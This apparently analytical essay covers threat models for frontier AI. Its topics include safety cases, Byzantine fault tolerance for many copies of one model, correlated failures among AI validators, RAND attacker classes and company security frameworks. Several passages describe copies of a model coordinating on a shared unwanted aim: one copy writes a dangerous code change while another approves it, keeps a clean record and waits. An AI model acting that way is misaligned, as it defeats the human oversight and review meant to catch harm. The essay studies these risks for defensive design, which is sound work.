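# Threat models for frontier AI: how strong an adversary to assume, and how copies of one model fail together

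## What a threat model is, and what it means to run many copies of one model

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The companies that build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, increasingly run them as agents that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Anyone judging whether such a system is safe has to start from some view of what could go wrong. A threat model is a statement of that view, covering what the defenders want to protect, against whom or what, and how much ability, knowledge and access they assume the source of the harm has.

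The idea of a threat model comes from computer security, where the source of harm is normally a person. With frontier AI, the model itself may be the source of harm, and a company may run thousands of copies of it at once. It was already hard to decide how strong an adversary to assume for a single system. With many copies, one also has to ask whether they fail one at a time or all together.

### The parts of a threat model

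Suppose a software company uses 1,000 coding agents, all running the same model, to develop its own product. Each agent gets one task a day, writes a code change and submits it for review. A threat model for this deployment begins with what the company wants to protect, such as its customers' records, and what counts as failure, such as a change that exposes those records going live.

Next, the company has to specify the source of harm, which might be an outsider who plants misleading text where an agent will read it, an employee with a login, or the model itself. It also has to specify that source's aims, abilities, knowledge and access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) offers a usable way to classify attackers by goal, knowledge and position. The goal may be to extract private data, alter what the agent does, or stop it working. Knowledge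 may be black-box (the attacker observes only inputs and outputs), gray-box (the attacker knows the design but not the learned numbers inside the model) or white-box (the attacker knows everything). The attacker may be an outsider with no account, a malicious user with a legitimate one, or someone who can tamper with the components from which the company builds its system. An attacker may also get a single attempt or keep up a campaign over many sessions.

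It helps to keep these entries separate, because an attacker can be strong on one and weak on another. Research tends to treat knowledge and capability as either present or absent, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes, but real attackers have varying levels of access. *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* (2019) criticises abstract work on machine learning for often assuming an attacker with unbounded capabilities. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still work well against real ones.

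A threat model also needs a companion list of whom the defenders trust. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) calls this a trust model, which assigns a level of trust to each class of people involved with the system. For the 1,000 agents, this list has to include whoever reviews their code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A company running 1,000 agents would therefore be tempted to give the reviewing to another agent. If that agent runs the same model, the company is trusting as a guard the same model that its threat model lists as a possible source of harm.

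### What rests on the threat model

A developer puts a threat model to use in a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It consists of objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

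Their illustrative sketch covers a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective defines risk as unacceptable if the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. The sketch then makes an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and a report from external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The scope allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and the developer has to prepare a new case once the system exceeds its allowances.

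An inability argument holds even if the model has the worst intentions, but only as long as the model remains unable to cause catastrophic harm. For considerably more dangerous models, Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue that the safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. Whether those arguments hold depends mostly on how strong an adversary developers assume. Even the early sketch relies on an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a staff member. How much protection this adds depends on whether the assistant and the model it monitors fail on the same inputs.

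Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers have borrowed more than their field's terminology. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on a developer's failure to find problems at the point of release. An aircraft, they point out, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. If they are right, a threat model written only at release comes too late, because the company has already chosen which model will do the work and which will check it.

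### Accidents, faults and adversaries

Feakins and colleagues also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard (a potential source of harm), a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm) and risk (the probability of harm combined with its severity). They suggest that what AI alignment researchers call a "threat model", a story about how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, is close to a hazardous event. In security, the term is narrower and means a description of an opponent. A frontier system needs both kinds of threat model because it can cause harm with or without an opponent.

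An accident is a harmful event that nobody intended. A fault is a defect in a component, or a departure from what the component should do, and it may cause no harm for years. A coding agent that misreads a date format has a fault, and if the misreading causes it to delete a table of customer records, the deletion is an accident. An adversary, by contrast, chooses its actions to reach an end that the defenders want to prevent. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2020) gives intention and capability as the distinguishing features of an attack.

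Unlike a fault, an adversary adapts when the defenders change something. If the company adds a second reviewer, the date-format error stays the same, and the second reviewer has a fair chance of catching it. An adversary looks for changes that both reviewers will pass. A failure rate from last month's testing therefore predicts next month's faults fairly well, but is a poor guide to next month's attacks. Distributed computing has a category that covers both, the Byzantine fault, in which a component may do anything, for any reason or none.

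Anyone writing a threat model for an AI has to decide whether the AI's behaviour might adapt to the defences as an opponent's would, but need not decide whether it has intentions in any rich sense. The word "adversary" is therefore best used without implying such intentions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) limits the word "autonomy" in a similar way, using it only for technical automation without a human in the loop, and not for independent volition.

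### Weights, contexts and copies

Training sets a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and they don't change in ordinary use. We denote the weights by ω and the context by x. The context is everything the model can draw on besides its weights: instructions, task, files, earlier messages, and its own output so far. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two Anthropic models of 2026, accept contexts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

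The model computes F(ω, x), a list of probabilities with one entry for every token that could come next. In a step called sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the context and runs the computation again. An answer, or a day's work by an agent, is a long sequence of such draws.

A copy is one running instance of the model with its own context. Two copies share ω, so they compute the same probabilities from the same context, apart from tiny numerical differences in the hardware. Their contexts can differ, and so can their random draws. Once two copies with identical contexts draw different tokens, their contexts differ too, and may become very different.

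How much the random draws help depends on how strongly the weights favor one output. Suppose two copies reach the same step with the same context and draw separately. If each has a 2% chance of writing something wrong, both get it wrong 0.04% of the time. If each has a 98% chance, both get it wrong 96% of the time. Sampling therefore makes rare errors unlikely to coincide, but it does very little when the model strongly favors a wrong answer. If the software always takes the most probable token, almost all the variation between copies disappears.

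Copies of a model do not automatically share memories. What one agent finds in a file reaches another only through a message, a shared document or later training. Copies also do not automatically share instructions, permissions or safeguards, which are part of the deployment, not the weights. But a company will often give all its agents the same ones, which gives them a second way to fail together.

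Research that OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 is a clear example of running many copies of one model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that researchers deployed thousands of agents on GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and gave each a different genetic change to study in data from mouse brain cells. The agents finished in 32 minutes. Each had its own context, but they all ran on the same model. If that model had learned something false about cholesterol, every agent studying a gene related to cholesterol could have repeated the error.

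Deployments of a thousand or more agents are no longer unusual at the leading companies. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* on September 17. Some of those agents may have run different versions of Claude, so the number of copies of any single model there may have been lower. In the same month OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on one famous mathematical problem, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*.

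### A thousand agents, three risks

A threat model for the 1,000 agents has to specify how much ability and intent to assume in each copy, and how one copy's behaviour relates to that of the others. Settling one of these does not settle the other. For example, a company may think its model is entirely well-meaning and still expect every copy to make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose first that the copies make mistakes independently, and that each agent has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of writing a dangerous change on any given day. With 1,000 agents, the company would see an average of one dangerous change a day. About 37% of days would have none, roughly one day in 275 would have five or more, and about one day in nine million would have ten or more. If a reviewer catches nine dangerous changes in ten, one gets through about every ten days. That may be far too many, but the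 company can count the failures, plan for them and reduce them with more review.

Suppose instead that the agents share one flaw. The model handles nearly everything correctly, but a certain passage in a widely used code library leads it to write a dangerous change. On one day in a thousand, that passage is in every agent's context. Each agent still has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, and the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 failures happen on the same day and the other 999 days have none. If the reviewers are copies of the same model with the same passage in context, they may approve all the dangerous changes. Testing agents one at a time, on tasks from many different days, would give the same 0.1% failure rate in both cases. The number of failures depends on how many agents have the passage in context, so if only 200 agents work with that library, 200 fail.

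Anthropic's own monitoring figures don't show whether blocked decisions were spread out or clustered. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) relays the company's view that individual agents rarely misbehave, with the warning that the consequences could grow as automation increases. In August, the monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in total. Spread evenly, that is about 700 a day, which would look like independent slips. But the monthly rate would be the same if they all happened in one afternoon, which would call for a quite different response.

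The remaining possibility is that the copies share a plan. They pursue a common unwanted aim and coordinate, either by exchanging messages or by each predicting what the others will do. The 0.1% figure no longer means anything, because failures no longer happen by chance. Two copies are enough, one to write the dangerous change and another to approve it. The approving copy can keep an excellent record by catching everyone else's honest mistakes. The company might learn little from a year without failures, because the plan could include waiting.

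That last feature is a reason to be wary of the assumption as well as of the agents, because a hypothesis that is consistent with every clean record is hard to test. But the means of coordination do exist. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said in interviews that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Because OpenAI set those objectives, this teamwork is evidence that copies can divide up work, but much weaker evidence that they would work together against the people who assigned it.

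## Faults under a fixed bound: from crashes to arbitrary behaviour

A bank would lose its ledger if the only computer holding it broke, so it keeps the full ledger on several computers, called replicas in distributed computing. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* sets out a general method for running replicas, in which they all start in the same state and carry out the same requests in the same order. The designers promise that the service will stay correct as long as no more than f of its N replicas are faulty. How large N must be depends on what a faulty replica may do.

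### Crashes, omissions and Byzantine faults

The mildest class is the crash fault, in which a replica works correctly until it stops for good. In an omission fault, the replica keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. A Byzantine fault allows any behaviour, including computing wrong results, sending conflicting messages to different replicas, and coordinating with other faulty replicas. Each class includes the milder ones, so a design that survives f Byzantine faults also survives f crashes.

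Surviving crashes takes fairly few replicas. Suppose up to f of N replicas may crash. If messages can be late, a replica cannot distinguish a crashed replica from a slow one, so it can wait for at most N − f replies before it acts. Any two groups of N − f replicas share at least N − 2f members. The ledger stays consistent if at least one replica is in both groups, because that replica carries the earlier decision into the later one. This gives N ≥ 2f + 1, or three replicas to survive one crash. Liskov's *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* recounts how a group at MIT developed a protocol for crashes in the 1980s and then extended it to arbitrary faults.

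When a coding agent deletes the wrong table, it responds on time but does the wrong thing. Only the Byzantine class, which allows arbitrary behaviour, covers this fault, because the agent has not crashed or lost a message. Much of the class's appeal for AI safety is that the analysis needs no theory of why a component misbehaves.

### Why three cannot tolerate one traitor

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants by messenger. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

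A commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 has to attack if the commander is loyal, and since he sees the same messages in both cases, he has to attack in both.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. Lieutenant 2 receives the order "retreat" from him, but hears from Lieutenant 1 that the order was "attack". By the same reasoning as before, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the commander, so he retreats while Lieutenant 1, who is also loyal, attacks. A better rule would not have prevented this, because the messages do not contain the information it would need. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, which often go wrong in this field,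 and refer them to an earlier rigorous proof.

The general bound follows from the three-general case. Suppose a protocol let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three real generals could then run it by each simulating f of the 3f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f simulated generals, which the protocol tolerates by assumption. The three real generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible. So N must be at least 3f + 1.

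Four generals can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of his three values. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant holds at least two true values. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and reach the same decision. With more traitors, the generals also have to relay the relayed messages. Seven generals with up to two traitors need 156 messages to pass on one order this way.

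The overlap argument for crashes, extended to arbitrary faults, gives the same bound. Two groups of N − f replicas share at least N − 2f members, but f of those may misreport the earlier decision. The overlap therefore needs at least f + 1 members to guarantee a correct one, which gives N ≥ 3f + 1. With seven replicas and f = 2, each decision needs the agreement of five replicas, and any two groups of five share at least three.

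Lamport and colleagues show that accepting approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, does not make the problem easier. Unforgeable signatures do make it easier. If Lieutenant 2 cannot fake the commander's signature, he cannot invent an order, and a solution exists for any number of traitors. But a signature establishes only who sent what. A majority vote on the answer to a question still needs more correct voters than faulty ones, even if every message is signed. A company could have a perfect signed record of which agent approved which code change and still have approved a dangerous one.

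### Victims fixed in advance, or picked along the way

The bound f limits how many replicas an adversary may corrupt, but adversaries also differ in when they choose those replicas. A static adversary chooses them all before the protocol starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses them as it watches the protocol run, up to the same total.

When a system relies on chance, it matters a lot whether the adversary must choose its targets in advance. Suppose 1,000 replicas draw a random committee of seven to decide for everyone, and the adversary can corrupt 100 replicas. If it has to choose them before the draw, it gets a majority of the committee about one time in 380. If it is adaptive and can wait for the draw, it can corrupt four of the seven and get a majority every time. *Efficient Adaptively-Secure Byzantine Agreement for Long Messages*, by Bhangale, Liu-Zhang and colleagues, presents protocols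 for the adaptive case whose communication grows in proportion to the number of parties. In one earlier line of work, it grew with the square of that number.

Both kinds of adversary can still make only a limited number of components fail. That limit makes sense if each new failure takes the attacker more work, such as stealing another password. It makes much less sense for copies of one model, because an attacker who has found a passage that misleads one copy can try the same passage on the others.

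### What the number f takes for granted

The 3f + 1 theorem guarantees agreement whenever at most f replicas are faulty, whatever the cause, so it does not require faults to be independent. Independence matters earlier, when an engineer chooses f.

Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, trace the habit of counting faults to the earliest work on fault-tolerant computing, including a project to design a fly-by-wire aircraft system. If each of N replicas is faulty with probability p, independently of the rest, the probability that at most f are faulty is

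P(f) = Σ C(N, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to i = f,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i replicas out of N. The engineer sets a target reliability and takes the smallest f for which P(f) reaches it.

With seven replicas, f = 2, p = 1% (an invented figure) and independent faults, more than two replicas are faulty about one time in 29,000. Now suppose four of the seven run the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in its weights causes a fault on the task at hand. All four fail together, so the bound breaks about one time in 100. The other three replicas, each running something different, make almost no difference to that number. The model is as reliable as before, but the formula that gave one in 29,000 no longer applies because the faults are not independent.

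One remedy is to remove the dependence. Engineers who build such systems recommend that each replica run different code on a different operating system, under a different administrator. Another is to keep the dependence and raise f. If four replicas can fail together, f = 4 and the system needs at least 13 replicas. But this works only if the extra replicas run other models. If the company adds replicas in the same mix, with four in every seven running one model, f grows in proportion to N and no number of replicas is enough. Under the counting rule, a model that may fail as a whole must run on fewer than a third of the replicas.

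### Listing the sets that can fail together

A limit on the number of faults treats all groups of f replicas alike. The alternative is to list the groups that might fail together. *General adversaries in unconditional multi party computation* credits Hirt and Maurer with bringing this idea to multi-party computation, in which several players compute a joint result without trusting one another. The paper defines an adversary structure as the collection of all sets of players that a protocol allows to cheat together.

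Hirt and Maurer proved exact conditions for protocols that do not rely on cryptographic assumptions. If the cheating players only pool what they learn, no two sets in the structure (the sets of players that might cheat together) may cover all the players. If the cheating players can behave arbitrarily, even three sets together must leave out at least one player. When the structure consists of all sets of up to f players, three sets can cover at most 3f players, so the second condition reduces to the familiar bound N > 3f.

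Junqueira and Marzullo reach an equivalent condition starting from reliability engineering. They define a core as a minimal set of replicas whose probability of all failing is low enough to meet the target reliability. A survivor set is a minimal set that includes at least one member of every core. In every run, at least one survivor set consists entirely of correct replicas. If the only assumption is that at most f of the N replicas fail, each core has f + 1 members and each survivor set has N − f.

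Junqueira and Marzullo's example with five processes, a, b, c, d and e, shows how the extra detail can reduce the number of processes needed. Any two of a, b and c may fail together, while d and e fail only alone. Since two processes can fail at once, the counting rule gives f = 2 and requires seven processes. But no three of the possible fault sets cover all five processes, and Junqueira and Marzullo give an algorithm that reaches agreement with those five. Five are enough only because d and e are known never to fail along with another process.

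That knowledge is hard to get. Junqueira and Marzullo note that finding the smallest core from failure probabilities is computationally intractable in general, but they describe a simple case in which each replica has a color, replicas of the same color tend to fail together, and different colors fail independently. An engineer can then test whether a set is a core by multiplying one failure probability per color. For AI systems, the model is an obvious choice of color, but probably not the only one, because replicas may also share instructions or a document in their contexts. With several overlapping attributes, the problem becomes intractable again. Engineers still have to judge which failures are dependent, but they record that judgement in a list that a reviewer can dispute, rather than in a single number.

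### Seven replicas and four models

In one example, seven replicas each run a language model, and the protocol is built to tolerate two faulty replicas (f = 2). The example assumes that all replicas running the same model may fail together, that no two models fail at once, and that the models have separate flaws. Whether separately trained models have separate flaws is an empirical question.

| Replicas per model | Most replicas lost to one flaw | Within f = 2? | Can three fault sets cover all seven? |
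|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 4, 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | No | No |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | Yes | No |

With three models or fewer, the fault sets together cover every replica, so no protocol can guarantee agreement. The argument is the same as for the three generals, with a whole model in place of each general. At least four models are necessary, and with exactly four, an ordinary protocol for f = 2 can handle only a split of two, two, two and one replicas.

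In the split of four, one, one and one, model A runs four replicas and models B, C and D run one each. A protocol that tolerates up to f = 2 faulty replicas is unsafe here, because a flaw in A corrupts four. A protocol designed around the sets of replicas that can fail together can still work, since B, C and D are correct whenever A fails. Such a protocol has to weigh votes differently. Four matching answers from A are weak evidence because they could all come from one flaw. Matching answers from B and C must include at least one from a correct replica, because two models never fail together.

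The uneven split tolerates fewer independent faults. If any two machines might also break down for unrelated reasons, its fault sets include all the replicas on A, the pair B and C, and a pair containing D. Together, those three sets cover every replica. The even split still tolerates these faults, because none of its fault sets has more than two members.

If two models might fail at once, the system needs seven different models, by the same 3f + 1 rule applied to models instead of machines. If the flaw is in instructions that all seven replicas share, they can all fail together, and no assignment of models to replicas helps.

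### Two proposals for AI systems

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to pass critical decisions through 3f + 1 AI modules. One module acts as leader and proposes an output. The others confirm to one another that they have all received the same proposal, and the system acts once at least 2f + 1 have committed to it. A supervisor can restart or isolate a module that keeps deviating from the rest. Tolerating a single fault takes four modules and about four times the computation.

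The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. deVadoss and Artzt allow all the modules to be the same model, but they recommend different architectures, training data and vendors, because a single flaw that affects more than f modules voids the guarantee. Their precedent is the Space Shuttle, which had four main computers running identical software and a fifth running independently written backup software. They concede that modules that share a bad objective could consistently agree on a bad decision.

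I do not think these concessions are minor, because they leave open how anyone would choose f.

Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from field records, but for trained models f depends on which flaws the models share, and developers rarely know that in advance. In one of the paper's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the four learned from similar data, the outvoted module may well be right.

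*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) drops the assumption of independence. It considers an AI agent that proposes changes to a company's cloud systems. In one scenario, the agent is asked to free up disk space and misunderstands a folder named "active", which holds the only usable backups of a database. Classical agreement protocols would carry out the deletion on every machine. The paper's system instead sends each proposal to a panel of AI validators, which vote to approve or reject it. The system estimates from past cases how strongly the validators' mistakes correlate, and it treats validators from the same model family as highly correlated unless the data justify a lower estimate. Riskier proposals need a less correlated panel and a larger weighted vote in favour, and validators in certain critical roles can veto.

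He and Yu tested a prototype on synthetic scenarios, with 120 unsafe proposals in the held-out set and five runs of each:

| Who validates | Unsafe proposals approved |
|---|---|
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% |
| A panel running one model | 21.0% |
| The full system with a diverse panel | 0.3% |

The single-model panel did no better than one agent checking its own work, though the panel ran a compact model that may have been weaker than the agent's. The 0.3% amounts to about two approvals in 600 trials. The improvement came from the validators' specialist roles as well as from using different models. When He and Yu replaced those roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%.

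In a separate simulation, He and Yu raised the correlation between validators' mistakes from zero to one, and unsafe approvals under the full system rose from 0.1% to 8.4%. They therefore offer an estimate of the remaining risk rather than a guarantee of safety, and users have to renew it whenever the models or tasks change. The estimate is weaker than the guarantee that 3f + 1 provides, but it is based on something a company can measure.

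### What a vote means when the output is text

Lamport and colleagues state that majority voting relies on all nonfaulty processors producing the same output from the same input. Ledgers should meet this condition, matching to the last digit after processing the same payments, but two coding agents that fix the same bug correctly will probably write different code.

The formal guarantee therefore ensures very little. *Efficient Extensions for Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement via Weak Agreement* (2025) defines the problem as requiring the parties to agree on a common output, which must match their input if they all start with the same one. When seven correct replicas start with seven differently worded answers, the condition on inputs never applies, so the protocol can settle on a default value or a faulty replica's answer and still meet the definition. With numerical answers, the protocol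 can instead output the median, which is reasonable if most readings are correct, but essays have no median.

If every replica ran the same model on the same context and always picked the most probable token, correct replicas would produce nearly identical text. A vote would then catch a broken machine or a tampered copy, but not a fault in the weights, because every replica would make the same mistake in the same words.

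deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to a common decision space, such as a short list of actions, and He and Yu's validators do this by voting only to approve or reject. The replicas then vote on one fixed text, so their votes are comparable again. The vote now measures something else, though. It shows whether the validators accept this text, and a proposer that behaves as an adversary can look for the most harmful text that they will accept.

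Even then, somebody has to define a faulty vote. In distributed computing, a replica is correct if it follows its program. A language model that runs its weights exactly as trained is correct in that sense, even if it approves a dangerous change. He and Yu need an outside standard, so they label each scenario using fixed rules about its outcome, and two authors check the labels. They could not classify 40 of the 500 scenarios as safe or unsafe without more information, and they excluded those from the main results. A company with 1,000 coding agents would have to decide how to handle such cases every day.

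## How strong a human attacker to assume

A Byzantine fault can have any cause. This generality suits a proof, but it doesn't help a company decide how much to spend on guards, background checks and isolated networks. When the source of harm is a person, the company can ask how skilled the attacker is, how much money and time they have, what access they start with, and whether anyone inside the company is helping them.

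How strong an attacker to assume depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to steal a model's weights has to get into the company's systems, while someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may need only an account.

### Five classes of attacker

The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on what it would take to prevent the theft of a frontier model's weights. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the research know-how behind the models, which is harder to guard.

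| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
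| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The assurance is weaker at the higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, whereas one could plausibly claim that an SL5 system stops most top-priority state operations. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from the national security community. A 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sets out requirements for that level but does not show that anyone can meet them.

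The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company could face one without being any government's top target.

RAND acknowledges that putting all attackers on a single scale is a simplification. Insiders fit the scale worst. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget or hacking skill, but already has a login. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defenses only partly overlap. As a result, a company that aims for SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

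To connect attackers with defences, RAND listed 38 ways to attack and asked experts how likely a single operation from each class was to succeed at each one. The scores assume one attempt against an average technology company with basic security. If a particular attack works 5% of the time and 20 groups try it independently, at least one succeeds about 64% of the time. Many weak attackers can therefore be a bigger problem than one fairly strong attacker, which the class number alone does not show.

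The experts mostly agreed about the weaker classes of attacker but disagreed about the stronger ones. Their views on the top levels ranged from thinking SL3 is enough against everybody to thinking no system will ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also had less evidence about the stronger classes, because most state attacks never become public. The upper half of the scale is useful as a common vocabulary, but I would put little weight on any particular score in it.

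Weak attackers also succeed more often than you would expect from their resources. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed passwords, faulty configurations and former employees as workable routes even for OC1, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

### Whom the companies plan to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one list of protections the company plans to implement itself and another it recommends for the whole industry, and the two lists are based on different assumptions about the attacker.

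Anthropic's plan builds on a package of protections called ASL-3. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the package is meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft. The original ASL-3 security standard did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In RAND's terms, it excluded much of OC4 and all of OC5.

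Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further. For models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it wants a strong argument that neither users backed by top-tier states nor insiders, including the chief executive, could cause much more harm. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's reason is that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not. Because the strongest attackers appear in these recommendations, a reader who mistakes the recommendations for promises will overestimate the protection.

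The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High biological or chemical capability triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, but that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at Critical. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation. By August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company was preparing another version.

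Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insider attacks, so it seems low for weights that could help someone build a weapon.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no fixed attacker strength for companies to assume. Each signatory states which attackers its security is meant to stop. The list must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, so a company that does not expect a foreign state to attack it could leave states out.

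### Novices and well-funded teams

Most companies define their misuse thresholds by the person the model would help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the wording of the weapons thresholds shows whom each company has in mind. METR quotes an earlier Anthropic policy, so the table uses the current one instead.

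| Framework | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Novices with a basic relevant background, creating known threats | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Actors with low to medium resources | None |
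| EU Code of Practice | Each company defines its own risk tiers | Each company defines its own risk tiers |

Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a non-novel weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can substitute for rare expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

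The 2025 policy had described the stronger attacker as a moderately resourced state programme. The new definition is easier to apply because it specifies what the team has and lacks. It also shifts attention from who the attackers are to what the model supplies that they lack.

Both companies measure a model's help to an attacker against a fixed baseline in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its example for CB-2. If they instead compared each new model with the one before it, many small increases in help could eventually enable a novice to make a weapon without any one model crossing a threshold.

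In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The two findings are compatible because helping a team takes less capability than replacing the specialist it lacks. But the line between the two is a matter of judgement, and nobody can settle it by letting a funded team try to build such a weapon.

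Some analysts deliberately start with weak attackers. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe each cyber risk by an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They recommend first testing the scenarios that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the model cannot help with those, they argue, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

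This seems right for a task that a novice can do from start to finish at a keyboard. It is less convincing when the attacker needs many different skills. A novice may fail at the third step no matter how good the model's advice on the tenth is, while an expert who is stuck only on the tenth gets the help they were missing. A test on novices would then show no effect, even though the model could still be dangerous.

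### A trial of novices and a simulated expert

The largest direct measurement of a weak attacker in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 AI models. They attempted a series of tasks chosen to represent work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

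Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly tripled a novice's chances. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

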